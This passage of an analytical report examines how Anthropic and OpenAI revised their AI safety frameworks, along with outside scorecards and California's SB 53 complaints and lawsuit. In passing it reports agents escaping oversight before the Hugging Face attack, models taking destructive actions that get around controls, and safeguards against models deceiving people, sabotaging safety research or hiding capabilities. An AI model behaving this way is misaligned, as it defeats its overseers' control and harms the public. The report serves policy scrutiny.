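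Silence from current staff is also hard to interpret. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explains why staff might censor themselves even with an official reviewer. Confidentiality agreements may make them afraid of breaching a contract. Groups are also more prone to dishonesty when their members share a reward, which could be a launch or a rise in the company's value. The paper suggests credibly anonymous interviews and having managers explain clearly what employees are free to say. Ali and colleagues met similar reluctance at ordinary technology companies, where they contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many who refused cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

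Some accounts describe norms that favour caution. Korbak posted about being free to criticise OpenAI, although the company dismissed him within three weeks. OpenAI's research leaders described safety debates as daily and often highly critical, but they were defending the dismissals at the time.

Mowshowitz, who works for neither company, finds that Anthropic works hard on its safety culture. He says this shows in conversation, particularly with technical staff, who he thinks feel more responsibility than people at other laboratories. He has also met many people at Anthropic who don't share that culture and expect to muddle through because they are better at operations than their rivals. This sounds like the overconfidence that Robinson described at OpenAI. Mowshowitz's impressions are one person's and come from conversations, and people may talk more cautiously to a well-known critic than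 in a launch meeting.

Achiam's statement probably deserves more weight than any of these, or than most of the resignations. He was still at OpenAI when he agreed with the substance of an attack on it, and he had little to gain from doing so. He also said Robinson had not arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk, which makes it less likely that Robinson was looking for confirmation. Two well-placed people therefore agree that safety engineering at OpenAI lagged behind its models, but neither has shown that a particular launch would have gone differently if safety engineering had kept up.

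## How safety frameworks were rewritten as they began to bind

Anthropic published eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and it keeps dated copies of the old versions online. Readers can compare them to establish fairly precisely what the company gave up and when, but it is much harder to establish why.

### The promise to pause

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models by AI Safety Level, or ASL, a scale loosely based on the biosafety levels of labs that handle dangerous organisms. Its best model at the time, Claude 2, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Each higher level required stronger safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

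Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the requirements for the AI Safety Level (ASL) it was reaching. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. If a model overshot a level during training, staff would lock down its weights and executives would consider deleting them. The company expected its main ASL-3 commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two.

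Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe, but even then it would consult governments before loosening its rules. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British support for such policies, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" its protocols and called the pause perhaps their most notable part.

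Anthropic's board could always amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as long as the company updated the document before acting on the change.

### Missed requirements, then easier ones

In its public version log, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Staff replaced some placeholder autonomy tests without amending the policy, although the policy arguably required an amendment. In one area, they had not designed the tests to establish a required safety margin, under which the tests should flag a model at about a sixth of the effective computing power that would make it dangerous.

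Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in October 2024, extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic had just missed both requirements. It explained that the three-month schedule made teams favour frequent tests over good ones, and that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, and Anthropic was evidently tracking its compliance, since it reported a delay of only three days. Still, it resolved both problems by making compliance easier. The new version was not simply a relaxation, because it also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

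### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including tests for early warning signs, before it trained an ASL-3 model. The aim was to decide on the next set of precautions before a finished model needed them.

Version 2.1 dropped that promise on 31 March 2025. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 safeguards. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, so defining each level in advance "would add unnecessary complexity". But the entry in Anthropic's version log describes "minor updates" and mentions only a new commitment to reconsider the thresholds from time to time.

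Anthropic did keep part of the promise. By May 2025 it had described the next capability thresholds, including the ability to help a team with the skills of newly qualified biology PhDs approximate a world-class state weapons programme. It did not specify the safeguards such a model would need, and wrote only that it planned to add more information later. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the company never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards before abandoning them.

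Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the Opus 4 release, and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which covers theft of a model's weights. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. A footnote defines sophisticated insiders as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, regardless of skill, so the standard no longer covered theft by the employees best placed to commit it. It also excluded state-sponsored attackers who target Anthropic specifically, whereas the 2023 text had promised that even states could not steal an ASL-3 model without significant expense.

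Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of novices getting help with weapons from an unguarded model. That was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, than through theft. The argument is reasonable as a ranking of risks but weaker as a reason for leaving insiders out altogether, because one employee who posted the weights online would give every novice an unguarded copy.

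Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, has said that staff disagreed about whether the standard was ever meant to stop skilled employees with authorised access. He thought stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. If the standard was meant to cover them, Anthropic was about to miss it and changed it the week before launch. If it was not, the edit mostly recorded what the security team had been aiming for. Both accounts are consistent with the two versions of the text.

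### Version 3.0 and after

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic still promised to pause training if a model needed ASL-3 security that was not ready. But it had softened the rule by letting executives approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, and it expected to need measures stricter than these only rarely.

Version 3.0 (24 February 2026) removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic moved the strictest requirements, including protection against theft by states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, writing that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing ASL-3 protections as an unconditional commitment. It still promised to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they were better and it could adopt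 them at similar cost, though this would not necessarily mean delaying a model.

In exchange, the company took on new publishing duties. Besides the regular Risk Reports, it now issues a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated safety goals that the company describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 then removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. Less was at stake than the timing suggests. Crossing AI R&D-4 would not have forced a pause, since the security it required was already in place. Anthropic would have had to argue in detail that it had controlled the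 risk of a model pursuing goals of its own, and it was already publishing a report on much the same subject for Opus 4.6.

Later revisions went in different directions. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the remaining research threshold, which a model reaches if it can compress two years of AI progress into one. Some readers had wondered whether doubling researchers' productivity would be enough, and Anthropic answered that overall progress has to double, which is harder. The 2025 policy estimated that effective computing power grew 35-fold in a typical year: 4.2-fold from extra computing, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and threefold from improvements made after training. Two years of growth in one would be roughly 1,000-fold. If only the researchers' contributions doubled in speed, growth would be about 300-fold (4.2 × 2.8² × 3²). Anthropic chose the interpretation that takes longer to trigger,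 but the 2025 definition had already used it, so the change does seem to have been a clarification.

Version 3.2 was stricter because it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists that change alongside changes to redactions and governance. In November the company announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

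Some early evidence suggests that nonbinding goals can get work done. By April, Anthropic had met two such goals, though one was only to launch some security research projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a harder goal, which was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its public reward programme. The company had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 2027, and it finished in October 2026. But Anthropic judged its own success, and meeting the goal did not require anyone to hold back a model.

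### What each company allows itself if a rival goes first

Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic widened its clause about rivals. In the second version, the 2023 emergency exception became a footnote covering any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Version 3.0 reversed the default, so Anthropic no longer has to show that rivals are careless before it can go ahead.

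OpenAI adopted its own clause in April 2025, when it was releasing models more often and noted that more laboratories were doing frontier work. The clause sets stricter conditions than Anthropic's footnote does.

| Text | What rivals must have done | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Brought the world close to imminent catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments and make the case publicly where possible |
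| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Passed a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its required safeguards | Confirm the facts, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk, say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
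| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Nothing | Continue without meeting the industry-wide recommendations | Delay if it has a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor can make a strong safety case and it cannot |

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival does restrict the company, but it ties the minimum to the most careless developer. The condition about overall risk has a similar weakness. If one unprotected model is already available, another adds little danger. Five companies could each correctly conclude that their own model added little risk, and none would have a reason to restore its safeguards first.

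Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without anyone invoking the clause. OpenAI tells its Safety Advisory Group to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The company must publicly acknowledge when it adjusts the level of safeguards it requires, but that duty does not clearly apply when reviewers judge a model less strictly because a similar one is already on sale.

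OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical ability. Astra apparently reached that level before any update. OpenAI had stated only an expectation, but the case shows that a company can release a model at its highest danger level without first rewriting its rules. OpenAI had less need to rewrite them because the framework lets its leaders accept whatever risk remains. Anthropic had made a firmer promise, so it had to amend its framework visibly to change course. A framework may therefore stay unchanged only because its wording was already loose enough.

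### The case for dropping the pause

Barkett and colleagues proposed judging revisions by whether they follow safety information or competition, and by whether they loosen the rules. Anthropic's record does not fit either pattern neatly, because its promises about stopping mostly became weaker while its promises about publishing mostly became stronger. Several changes came shortly before a rule would have been expensive to follow, but the timing does not establish whether the expense was the reason. For that, we depend on what the people who made the changes say.

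Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It says the world could end up less safe as a result. The company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

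In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added that events had not gone as it hoped in 2023, when it expected thresholds to produce clear evidence of danger that would persuade governments and other companies to act. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The US government had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. Higher levels would also need some protections that no company could provide alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

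The competition argument depends on Anthropic's presence at the frontier reducing risk by more than its own models add. That may be true, but the company has a commercial interest in believing it. Any of its rivals could make the same argument, and each company that does so gives the others another reason not to stop. Competition also does not explain why the old policy was inadequate, since the footnote already let Anthropic lower its requirements if others were careless.

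Karnofsky argued that the old rule was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would need safeguards it could not build in time, so the declaration would amount to a pause, perhaps for years. Everyone assessing the model knew this. He described enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

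A simple calculation shows how this could happen even to evaluators who want to be careful. To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, they should declare that a model has crossed a threshold when

p > C / (C + M)

where p is the probability that it has crossed, C is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of missing a real danger. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 4, they should declare at any probability above 20%. If a false alarm now means a long pause and costs 16, they should wait until the probability passes 80%. Evidence that leaves the matter at 50% would produce opposite reports under the two rules, with no change in the model or in anyone's honesty.

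This seems to me the better of the two arguments, and it is also an admission that the written rule had force.

The safety framework apparently influenced people's assessments well before it could stop a launch. Anthropic's use of ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 fits this account too. The company applied them without proof that the model needed them, but they were ready and, by its description, affordable.

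Instead of removing the penalty, Anthropic could have kept the rule and let outsiders who would lose nothing from a pause make the judgement. The pressure may also have only moved, since under version 3.0 a clear lead can oblige the company to delay, which gives its staff a reason to conclude that competitors are close behind.

### Whether the promise was ever a constraint

Critics reply that a promise the company can withdraw once it becomes burdensome never constrained anything. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), accepts that announcing the change was more honest than quietly breaking the rule later. But he argues that people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to support Anthropic, and that the remaining commitments are "only statements of intent". He also objects that the company may now cross dangerous thresholds first, whereas the old footnote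 applied only if a rival had crossed them or was close to doing so. He is right if Anthropic is slightly ahead, but the new policy still requires it to delay if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's defenders correctly point out that the policy's text always allowed amendments, but some employees described it differently. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Karnofsky had always regarded the first version as a draft to improve on. Colleagues disagreed about how firm the policy was, and its text could not settle the question. In that respect, the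 strength of the written commitment depended on an informal understanding.

The policy appears to have constrained at least some decisions. Anthropic says it led the company to develop better classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. Karnofsky thinks the company would not have achieved the same resistance to jailbreaks without something like the policy, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. Both have an interest in crediting the policy, but the explanation is specific and plausible.

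The evidence on the promise to pause is much weaker. Anthropic withdrew it before publicly finding that any model required a pause, so there is no clear case of the company obeying or breaking it. Karnofsky doubted that such a policy would make any frontier company stop for long on its own. Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic probably would not have paused, which is partly why the change worried them less than it worried others.

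They see three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote, which would have tempted it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something in return. They reacted rather negatively at first but now prefer the third option. They also value the Risk Reports for covering models that only staff use.

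Williams and Freund still worry that a report admitting high risk but justifying release anyway will attract far less attention than a pause, which would have been a credible signal of danger. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and may weaken their own without publishing more in return. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and largely grades its own progress. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing models above a certain level, neither of which depends on what rivals do.

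They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for laws that would solve it. Anthropic's chief executive has since moved in that direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps the company has taken towards them. If Anthropic supported a binding duty to pause even when it was ahead of its competitors, that would be good evidence that it dropped its promise because of the collective problem and not simply because of the cost.

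A revisable promise can still influence a company if revising it is difficult or damaging, as in the cost model described earlier. Anthropic lost some trust over version 3.0, and Karnofsky says he spent about a year pushing for it. He began in February 2025, three months before Opus 4 and a year before the rewrite took effect, so version 3.0 was probably not a hasty response to one launch. There is no comparable public record of how the insider exclusion of May 2025 developed. Dated drafts of that footnote, read alongside the security team's progress reports, would show whether Anthropic changed the standard because its view of the threat had changed or because it was running out of time.

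## Outside checks on compliance and the laws behind them

Old versions of a framework show how a company's promises have changed, but not whether the company keeps its current ones. Outsiders have tried to check this by scoring what companies publish. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to follow their own frameworks, so outsiders can also accuse a company of breaking the law.

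### Scoring companies against their promises

Seven AI companies gave the White House eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, on matters such as outside testing, security and public reporting. A year later, nine more had signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. It scores all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024, so a company that kept a promise but published no evidence scores zero for it.

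OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero, none got full marks, and the average was 17% (the paper also gives this average as 22.9%). The promises were often vague. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

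The indicator closest to a launch decision is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection earned that point, partly for making safety assessments a step before launch. OpenAI missed it despite having the highest total. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they have commercial reasons to advertise anyway. A company can therefore score well by keeping promises that conflict little with its commercial interests.

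*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, applies a tougher standard. It scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave lower marks for "may consider" than for "will". The median score was 18%. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting what competitors have already written down. Ten of the 12 got at least half marks for explaining how they decide whether to release a model, but the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, so its ranking warrants some caution.

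For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which cover testing, governance and record of harm as well as safety frameworks. The best grade was a C+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and the institute urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The French company Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own controls.

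| Company | White House commitments | Text of framework | Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI's score of 83% from Wang and colleagues is compatible with its 33% from SaferAI. The first measures whether a company had published some evidence of keeping a fairly loose promise, while the second measures how much the company's framework promised.

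These scores don't show what happened inside a company before a launch. SaferAI could give OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee without knowing whether the committee had ever advised against a release. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume company reports are truthful. It also acknowledges that it may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. The scorecards therefore measure written commitments and mostly leave out the informal norms that compete with them.

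SaferAI also warns that a careful company with sparse documentation could score below a careless one with a good framework. Its example of poor follow-through is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Outside reviewers with access to internal records could tell the two kinds of company apart. Anthropic promised such reviews roughly once a year in its 2025 policy, but they would check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the results were good.

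### Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a model card (a report on a model's tests and limits, much like a system card). The launch seemed to break promises that Nolan and Kahn (2025) describe in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. In its White House commitments, Google had agreed to publish such reports, and it had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct and at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

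Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It published a model card in April, after the public had been using the model for weeks. Google may well have kept the more important promise, to test the model, and been late only in reporting it. But the report was meant to let outsiders check, and they had no way to do so during those weeks.

No authority could fine Google, because the commitments were voluntary and carried no penalties. Google could also argue that it had kept the White House pledge, which, as Nolan and Kahn describe it, set no deadline. Google's 77% in the study by Wang and colleagues was based on evidence gathered only three months earlier, so a good record of publishing did not guarantee a report with the next model.

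### What California's law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when they release it. If a developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, the report must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

The same large companies must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A company that breaks its own framework can therefore face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

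SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, such as thresholds, safeguards and security, but lets the company decide what the thresholds and safeguards are. The company can also change them, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification. It could apparently rewrite a rule, release the model the next day and publish both documents three weeks later. In the cost model set out earlier, the law adds a modest fine if the company breaks a rule and the embarrassment of a public explanation if it rewrites one.

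Companies may not make materially misleading statements about their compliance, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could still be liable for failing to follow it.

SB 53 covers a wider range of harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But the law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would not cover a dangerous model that needed fewer. From 2027, a state department must consider every year whether to recommend a new definition of which models are covered.

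The law also protects employees who work on serious safety risks. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators such as METR, the nonprofit at the centre of Tomek Korbak's account of his dismissal from OpenAI. The employees best placed to compare a company's written commitments with its practice may therefore still be taking a risk when they talk to outside evaluators.

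### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI faced the first public accusation under the law within weeks. In early February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI launched it without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for such a model. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

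*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued these safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that autonomy, and it did not claim to have put the safeguards in place. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card released with the model.

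Critics objected to both steps. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not be sure about the model's autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

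OpenAI's reading may be what the drafters meant, but the company settled the question in the document that accompanied the launch, when the other reading would have required more work or a delay. This is consistent with commercial pressure influencing how an unclear rule is read, but doesn't prove that it did. Better evidence would be drafts from 2025 or the recollections of David Robinson, who led the drafting. OpenAI had apparently still not corrected the wording nine months later.

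The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

### The complaint about GPT-6 Astra

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times, with a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. This complaint rests on a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI published in May to meet legal requirements. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework commits the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for the three releases gave no tiers.

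OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with particular regulations.

This answer is weaker than the one OpenAI gave in February. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control, so testing a model under it would not replace the missing tier. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* does provide some relevant evidence, reporting that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls. But if OpenAI assigned no tier, it seems to have broken its own framework, and if it assigned one privately, it seems to have left a required summary out of its report. A court might still accept that the system cards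 were close enough.

The potential penalties under SB 53 are small. If each model counts as one violation, the maximum is $3 million, about what one day of delay cost in the earlier invented example. If each missing tier counts separately, the maximum is $12 million. The law does not specify how to count violations.

### California goes to court

California has acted against OpenAI, but mainly over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced the subpoena at the start of October and said the department was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law.

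California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The state is suing for public nuisance and for breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains. It wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, any profits made through the alleged misconduct, and court orders changing how the company works.

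OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. No court had ruled on the claims when the Associated Press reported the suit.

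These older laws may have more effect on safety promises than SB 53 does. A court order requiring OpenAI to change its testing would affect its work directly, whereas a company can pay a $1 million penalty and carry on as before. The state might also have struggled to build the case on SB 53's incident rules. They count a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although they have a separate category for models that deceive their developer in ways that greatly increase the danger.

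The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed the attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". His accusation is about informal norms, and he can compel a company to hand over records. If the case goes to trial, internal messages could show what staff knew and what their managers wanted, which no scorecard has been able to show.

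### New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's governor called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two other states have passed similar laws. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

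Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors could in principle see the internal decisions that scorecards miss, but they may have little to measure those decisions against. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, warns that such audits depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Early audits will probably check little more than whether a company ran the tests it promised.

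The European Union sets more of the requirements itself. Its AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a company can show it meets them by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that satisfies set criteria. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates what this involves. The developer defines tiers for each major risk, including at least one beyond its models' current capabilities, and describes the safeguards needed at each tier.

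Even so, the code does not specify where the tiers begin or which safeguards they need. METR wrote its example largely to match the code, but does not believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

The EU's penalties are far larger than California's. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million, three times the fine that would have made breaking the rule cost as much as waiting in the earlier example. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for the riskiest models, so there has been little time to see whether the EU will use this power.

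American officials have stopped a release without relying on any safety framework. The Future of Life Institute notes that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, under an export-control directive that cited national security. By contrast, the pledge that AI companies signed with President Trump in 2026 relies on the companies to police themselves, as the 2023 commitments did. Wang and colleagues recommend that any such pledge define what counts as compliance, and that signatories report on their progress, perhaps after six months.

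### Stronger rules or vaguer ones

A company that becomes legally liable for breaking its promises can keep them more carefully or promise less. SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because it penalises them for breaking an ambitious framework but not for having an unambitious one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that the law's minimum is roughly that a company adopt a plan of its choice, change it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it.

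Some frameworks did become vaguer as these laws approached. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework. In places xAI replaced "would" with "may". It also dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards, and changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases to a statement that it might. Google DeepMind's third version, from September 2025, no longer named the three councils that reviewed decisions. It also removed a numerical benchmark for models that speed up AI research, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace.

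Both companies made these changes before California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Their lawyers could have anticipated the law, since a legislator had proposed the bill in January and the EU had published its code in July. But competition was also intensifying, and neither company published the clear justification that SB 53 would now require, so the cause of the changes is uncertain.

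There is also evidence of the opposite effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, although some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers manipulation and loss of control, which its voluntary framework does not track as separate categories. The law apparently led OpenAI to make a more specific promise, which let a small watchdog notice that the tiers were missing, but OpenAI had not yet published them.

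In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which SaferAI considered less comprehensive than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time. A company with two such documents could put its firmest promises in the voluntary policy and hope that only the compliance framework is enforceable. But SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a court might decide that both count. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause eight weeks after the law took effect, but there is no good evidence that liability was the reason.

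Legal force has probably strengthened promises to publish, because anyone can see when a report is late or a tier is missing. It has strengthened promises to stop much less, because a law that requires OpenAI to follow its framework, for example, still leaves the company's leaders free to accept the remaining risk. Enforcement may also matter more than the size of the fine, if AI developers resemble the factories Short and Toffel studied, which kept their commitments better when regulators watched them closely.

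SaferAI's method could help settle whether legal liability makes companies cautious about what they promise. Reviewers who did not know the dates could score how firm each promise is in the old and new frameworks, separating promises to report from promises to halt. If liability does make companies cautious, the wording on halting should have loosened more in the documents that regulators can enforce than in those that remain voluntary.

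## Decisions in which the launch date prevailed

Scorecards and complaints rely mostly on what companies publish. Leaks, sworn testimony and one company's review of its own mistake also show, for a few releases, who objected beforehand and what managers decided. Nearly all of these cases involve OpenAI. In some, managers clearly put the launch date ahead of a request for more time, but in others the date's influence on the decision is much less certain.

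### GPT-4o

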